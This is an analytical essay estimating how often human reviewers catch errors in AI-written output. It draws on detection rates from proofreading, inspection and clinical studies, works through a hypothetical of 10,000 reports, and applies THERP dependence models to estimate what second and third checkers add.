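Few studies have measured how many errors people catch in AI output, so an estimate for a particular job has to be based on detection rates from older kinds of checking, and those rates vary widely.

### Detection rates side by side

A dash means that no false alarm rate is available.

| Task and study | Errors | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Did checkers know of the study? |
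|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting chips (Schoonard and colleagues) | Visible anomalies | 77% | 2% | Yes |
| Inspecting weapons parts (See) | Eight types of defect | 85% | 35% | Yes |
| Inspecting aircraft panels (FAA) | Cracks | 48% | 3% | Yes |
| Proofreading (Shafto) | Spelling | 76% | – | Yes |
| Proofreading (Shafto) | Grammar | 63% | – | Yes |
| Proofreading (Shafto) | Meaning | 39% | – | Yes |
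| Checking spreadsheets (Aurigemma and Panko) | Accidental errors | 56% | – | Yes |
| Reviewing a medical paper (Godlee and colleagues) | Planted weaknesses | 25% | – | Some did |
| Screening mammograms, one reader (Coolen and colleagues) | Cancers | 71% | 2.4% | No, routine work |
| Reading lung scans (Williams and colleagues) | Unexpected breast tumour | 34% | – | Yes, but not of the tumour |
| Checking a hospital pharmacy's doses (Cina and colleagues) | Dispensing errors | 79% | – | Routine work, with observers |
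| Checking medicines as a nurse, alone (Westbrook's group) | Planted errors | 66% | – | Yes |
| Checking a simulated patient's opioid (*Opioid Room of Horrors*) | Wrong drug, strength or form | 55% | – | Yes |
| Editing AI replies to patients (Biro and colleagues) | Inaccuracies and omissions | 33% | – | Yes |
| Rating mammograms with AI advice (Dratsch and colleagues) | Wrong AI ratings | 20 to 46% | 18 to 20% | Yes |
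| Moderating research papers (Zhao and colleagues) | Invented references | At most 21% | – | No, routine work |

The routine rates alone range from 21% or less to 79%, so whether people knew about the study explains little of this spread. Comparisons within a single experiment are more informative because the people and the task stay much the same.

Giving people a clear standard to compare against makes the largest difference. Radiologists' detection of the breast tumour rose from 34% to 97% when they had a list of things to look for, and nurses' detection of wrong-patient errors rose from 15% to 80% when they had a checklist that included verifying the patient's identifiers. But people also have to use the standard. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, only 60% of staff noticed that the name on the patient's wristband differed from the name in the record.

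The type of error matters nearly as much. Shafto's proofreaders had a detection rate 37 percentage points higher for spelling errors than for meaning errors, and detection rates for the errors in Anderson's spreadsheet ranged from 2% to 58%. Rarity lowered detection rates by about 20 points in the experiments on mammograms and on tools hidden among toys. A second, independent nurse added about 11 points, but a primed one made no measurable difference. The ranking is rough because researchers chose how strongly to vary each condition.

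### One reviewer and 10,000 outputs

Suppose that an AI system writes 10,000 short reports, that 100 of them contain one error each, and that one person reviews them all. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- Of the 100 errors, 20 are surface errors, 30 resemble grammar errors and 50 are meaning errors. The mix is invented.
- The reviewer finds each kind as often as Shafto's proofreaders did, even though errors were far more common in their passages.
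- The reviewer reads every report, and is as careful with the last as with the first.
- Nothing is missing from any report, so there are no omission errors.

| Kind of error | Errors | Detection rate | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 20 | 76% | 15.2 | 4.8 |
| Grammar-like | 30 | 63% | 18.9 | 11.1 |
| Meaning | 50 | 39% | 19.5 | 30.5 |
| All | 100 | 54% | 53.6 | 46.4 |

The reviewer misses about 46 errors, and two thirds of those are errors of meaning. The number missed would vary between about 37 and 56 from one batch to the next by chance alone.

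Shafto's rates come with no false alarm rates, so we have to assume one. If the reviewer wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 sound reports, there would be 495 false alarms, and only about one flag in ten would point to a real error. Of the reports that passed, 99.5% would be sound, compared with 99% before the review.

The reviewer could catch more errors by flagging more readily. A detection rate of 54% with a false alarm rate of 5% gives a d′ of about 1.7. With the same d′, a reviewer who caught 80 of the errors would also raise roughly 1,800 false alarms.

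### Changing the assumptions

Each row below changes one thing and keeps the rest of the example as it was.

| Changed assumption | Errors missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Undistracted pharmacists' detection rate in the Bath test (90%) | 10 |
| Hospital pharmacists' detection rate (79%) | 21 |
| All the errors are surface errors | 24 |
| Reviewers find 70% of meaning errors | 31 |
| All the errors are meaning errors | 61 |
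| Physicians' detection rates for AI drafts (25 to 35%) | 65 to 75 |
| Rarity lowers detection as much as it did for mammograms | 70 |
| The reviewer never opens half of the reports | 73 |

The pharmacists' rates give the most optimistic estimate but are probably the least relevant, because a pharmacist can check the medicine against the prescription. Few people who review an AI-written report have a correct version to check it against.

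The 70% detection rate for meaning errors comes from Panko, who gives it for typing errors that make another word, such as "love" for "live". Shafto's 39% is the safer choice because those typing errors usually make the sentence sound odd, while a wrong date or cause in a fluent report doesn't.

The row on rarity is based on two mammogram tests, in which radiologists' hit rate fell from 88 to 70% when cancers became rare. That is a drop of 0.65 standard deviations on the scale used in signal detection theory. An equal drop on that scale would lower Shafto's three rates to about 52, 37 and 18%. This adjustment is rough, because the two tests differed in more than prevalence and nobody has measured the effect for errors in text. But it shows that rarity alone could bring proofreaders' rates down to those of the physicians who edited AI drafts.

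The example's 1% error rate is also hypothetical, but it is close to the 1.47% of sentences that contained invented content in the clinical notes Asgari and colleagues studied. At that rate, 10,000 sentences would include 147 with invented content. A reviewer with Shafto's rate for meaning errors would miss about 90 of them, and one who did as well as the physicians would miss about 98. Newer models may produce fewer. The study's omission rate was higher, but it can't simply be added because an omission has no sentence of its own to count. Omissions, which the worked example leaves out, would still raise the total.

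### What a second reviewer would add

If two reviewers were fully independent, the chance that both missed an error would be the square of the miss rate for that kind of error. Both would miss 1.2 surface errors, 4.1 grammar-like errors and 18.6 meaning errors, or about 24 in total. This estimate is too low because it assumes that all errors of one kind are equally hard to find.

In the 2026 nurse trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a second check cut the share of errors missed by about a third, from 33.7% to 22.3%. If a second check reduced missed AI errors by the same proportion, reviewers would still miss about 31 of the 100. The trial was too small to give a precise estimate, and the extremes of its confidence intervals put the number missed anywhere from 21 to 44.

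Engineers who assess nuclear plants faced the same problem decades ago, because they needed to know how often an operator's error would get past the person checking it. Their best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out in draft three years before the final version. It starts with k, the chance that the second person would miss the error if the first had no influence at all. It then moves that chance some part of the way towards certainty:

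P(second misses, given that the first missed) = a + (1 − a)k

The degree of dependence, a, runs from 0 to 1. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) combined the handbook's separate formulas into this one. The handbook allows five values of a. The last two columns apply them to the nurse trial and the example, with each kind of error calculated separately.

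| Level of dependence | a | Chance that the second person also misses | Errors missed by both nurses, predicted | AI errors missed by both reviewers, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | k | 11.4% | 24 |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 12.5% | 25 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 14.5% | 27 |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + k) / 2 | 22.5% | 35 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 33.7% | 46 |

Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels of dependence with a person checking a tax return. Someone who adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it again in the same direction is likely to repeat any mistake, so dependence is high. Adding from the bottom up the second time makes dependence low, though a badly written 3 may still look like an 8. If the person waits a day and starts again without looking at the old sums, the two calculations are practically independent. Waiting doesn't help with an ambiguous instruction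 on the form, which the person will probably misread again. Similarly, two reviewers who share a false belief about the subject of an AI report are likely to miss the same errors that match that belief, even if they never talk to each other.

The nurses' actual figure, 22.3%, is almost exactly what the high level predicts. Solving the formula for a gives 0.49, which equals the correlation between the nurses' misses because the formula is the correlation equation rearranged.

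The close match is only weak evidence for the handbook's numbers, because the estimate of 0.49 is imprecise and averages two very different groups. Experienced nurses are close to the moderate level, but early-career nurses are at 1.3, which is impossible in this model because it means that a pair missed more errors than one nurse working alone. Swain and Guttmann called it a misconception that an operator who expects a check will become so much more careless that the plant would do better without a checker, and they knew of no case where this had happened. The early-career nurses may be such a case, although chance could explain their result.

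The values of a did not come from data either. Swain and Guttmann first tried equal steps of a quarter, a half and three quarters. They dropped these because even low dependence raised the chance of a double failure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 400, which they thought was too large a jump. They then picked values that gave believable answers and described them as interim. Yang and Park point out that engineers have used these values unchanged for more than 40 years.

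Yang and Park have begun to replace them with measurements. They studied students who ran a simulated reactor start-up, and estimated a for eight pairs of actions from how often a student who failed at one also failed at the other. The estimates ranged from 20% to 100%. Each depends on only one or two students who failed at both actions, and the actions were successive steps by one person, so the estimates are weak evidence about two reviewers.

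The trial therefore suggests two estimates for the AI example. If a second reviewer catches a third of the errors the first missed, 31 remain. If the overlap between the two reviewers is the same as in the trial, 35 remain, because both reviewers miss meaning errors more often than the nurses missed medication errors. No study shows which of these assumptions holds for other tasks.

### Third checkers and checks in name only

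For routine work, the handbook counts no benefit from checkers beyond the second. Swain and Guttmann cite an experiment in an electronics plant where the first inspection found 45% of the defects and the next two found about another 15% each, for a total of about 75%. Three independent inspections that each caught 45% of the defects present would have found 83%. Later inspections found much less, and after the sixth there was almost nothing more to gain. The inspectors knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge. Swain and Guttmann argue that a third or fourth checker in a power plant would expect to find nothing and might regard the task as make-work.

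A second check can also add little if the checker relies on the first person's judgment. In one assembly plant that Swain and Guttmann describe, an inspector was supposed to look up how tightly the assembler should fasten a part, then watch the meter on the wrench. Instead the inspector asked the assembler for the value. An analyst who assumed that this check caught 90% of errors would have underestimated the failures tenfold. In the AI example, a second reviewer who mostly confirmed the first one's opinion would leave the number of missed errors near 46.

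In its guidance on SPAR-H, a later method that borrowed THERP's five levels, the US nuclear regulator (NRC) attributes this kind of dependence to a shared mindset. SPAR-H sets dependence to at least moderate for a second checker and at least high for a third or fourth, but the NRC restricts that rule to checkers who stand at the operator's shoulder and whose relationship with the operator matters. Dependence is likely, for instance, if the checker and operator know and trust each other and don't use a form. New information can break this dependence, so a second reviewer of AI output should gain more from seeing the source material than from seeing the first reviewer's notes.

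Sanquist and Harrison report that one company has two analysts examine the same ultrasound data from a reactor at the same time. Neither learns the other's findings until both have finished, so neither is a "second" checker.

### Do rates from older tasks apply to AI output?

The main reason to expect reviewers to find a smaller share of errors in AI output is that the errors are often rare, varied and scattered through a large amount of sound work. Swain and Guttmann reviewed studies in which factory inspectors found between 30 and 90% of defects. The low rates came from jobs where 1% or less of the items were defective, inspectors only looked at finished work, and each item could have several types of defect. All three conditions apply to the 10,000 reports. Inspectors found the largest share of defects when defects were common, when inspectors took part in production, and when they had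 only one or a few well-defined faults to look for.

The handbook's own figures for a checker look much better, at an estimated 10% of errors missed with a written list and 20% without one. But it had no data on checkers in nuclear plants, so it extrapolated from factory inspectors and from its authors' experience in weapons production. It also assumes that the checker can see directly whether something is right, such as whether a valve is open. Finding most meaning errors in a report requires interpretation, so these figures don't apply to them.

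Reviewers will miss more errors when they have many reports to check. At the pace of Shafto's readers, 10,000 reports of 350 words would take nearly 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks. See and colleagues cite a recommendation to limit continuous visual inspection to two hours because attention declines. Few employers would pay for months of careful reading to find 54 errors, and a reviewer who reads faster, or skips reports that look routine, will find fewer. The detection rates that Panko collects all come from studies in which people examined every word, statement or formula.

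Better AI systems would lower the detection rate further, but they would still reduce the number of errors that get through. If a new model made 10 errors instead of 100, and its reviewer became so inattentive that they missed 80% of them, 8 would remain instead of 46. Once errors became rare enough, reading to find them would stop being useful. See and colleagues note that human inspection becomes ineffective when only one part in a million is defective, and factories instead watch for signs that the process has drifted. The equivalent for an AI system might be an alert when a source document is missing or out of date.

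The few direct studies suggest that reviewers catch errors in AI output about as often as proofreaders catch errors of meaning, or a little less often. Physicians caught 33% of faulty drafts, radiologists corrected 20 to 46% of wrong ratings, and the paid reviewers in Wen and colleagues' experiments caught 30 to 52% of wrong answers from models trained on human feedback. Reviewing AI output may be easier than these studies suggest, because Wen and colleagues' reviewers had only three minutes for a long passage and the radiologists had first seen ten correct ratings in a row. It is also unclear how much of the difficulty is specific to AI, because people judged fallacies more leniently when they believed a person had written them.

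The older detection rates for surface errors may be too high, since few physicians corrected the misspelled medicine. But only a fifth of the errors in the example are surface errors, so halving their detection rate would raise the total missed only from 46 to 54.

All of these rates describe people who read and judge, but reviewers of AI output can often use more reliable checks. They can run a program to see whether it works. In the railway experiment, adding a tester to a code reader helped more than adding a second reader. Reviewers can also look things up. Suppose that 20 of the 50 meaning errors are false references or misquoted figures, and that a reviewer who opens every source finds 95% of those. One reviewer would then miss about 35 errors instead of 46, which is as good as adding a second reviewer with high dependence. But the reviewer would also have to open the sources for the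 sound reports.

Targeted review saves time, but the reviewer never sees errors in the reports that aren't selected. If software selects 1,000 of the 10,000 reports for a person to read, and these contain 80 of the 100 errors, the other 20 are missed automatically. At the original detection rate of 54%, the reviewer finds 43 errors and 57 are missed in total, 11 more than if the same person had read everything. To break even, the reviewer would have to find 67% of the errors in the selected reports. That is plausible, because the reviewer could spend ten times as long on each report, and 8% of the reports would contain an error instead of 1%. The radiologists' detection rate rose by 18 percentage points when cancers became common, more than the 13 needed here, but half of their images showed cancer, compared with 8% of these reports containing an error.
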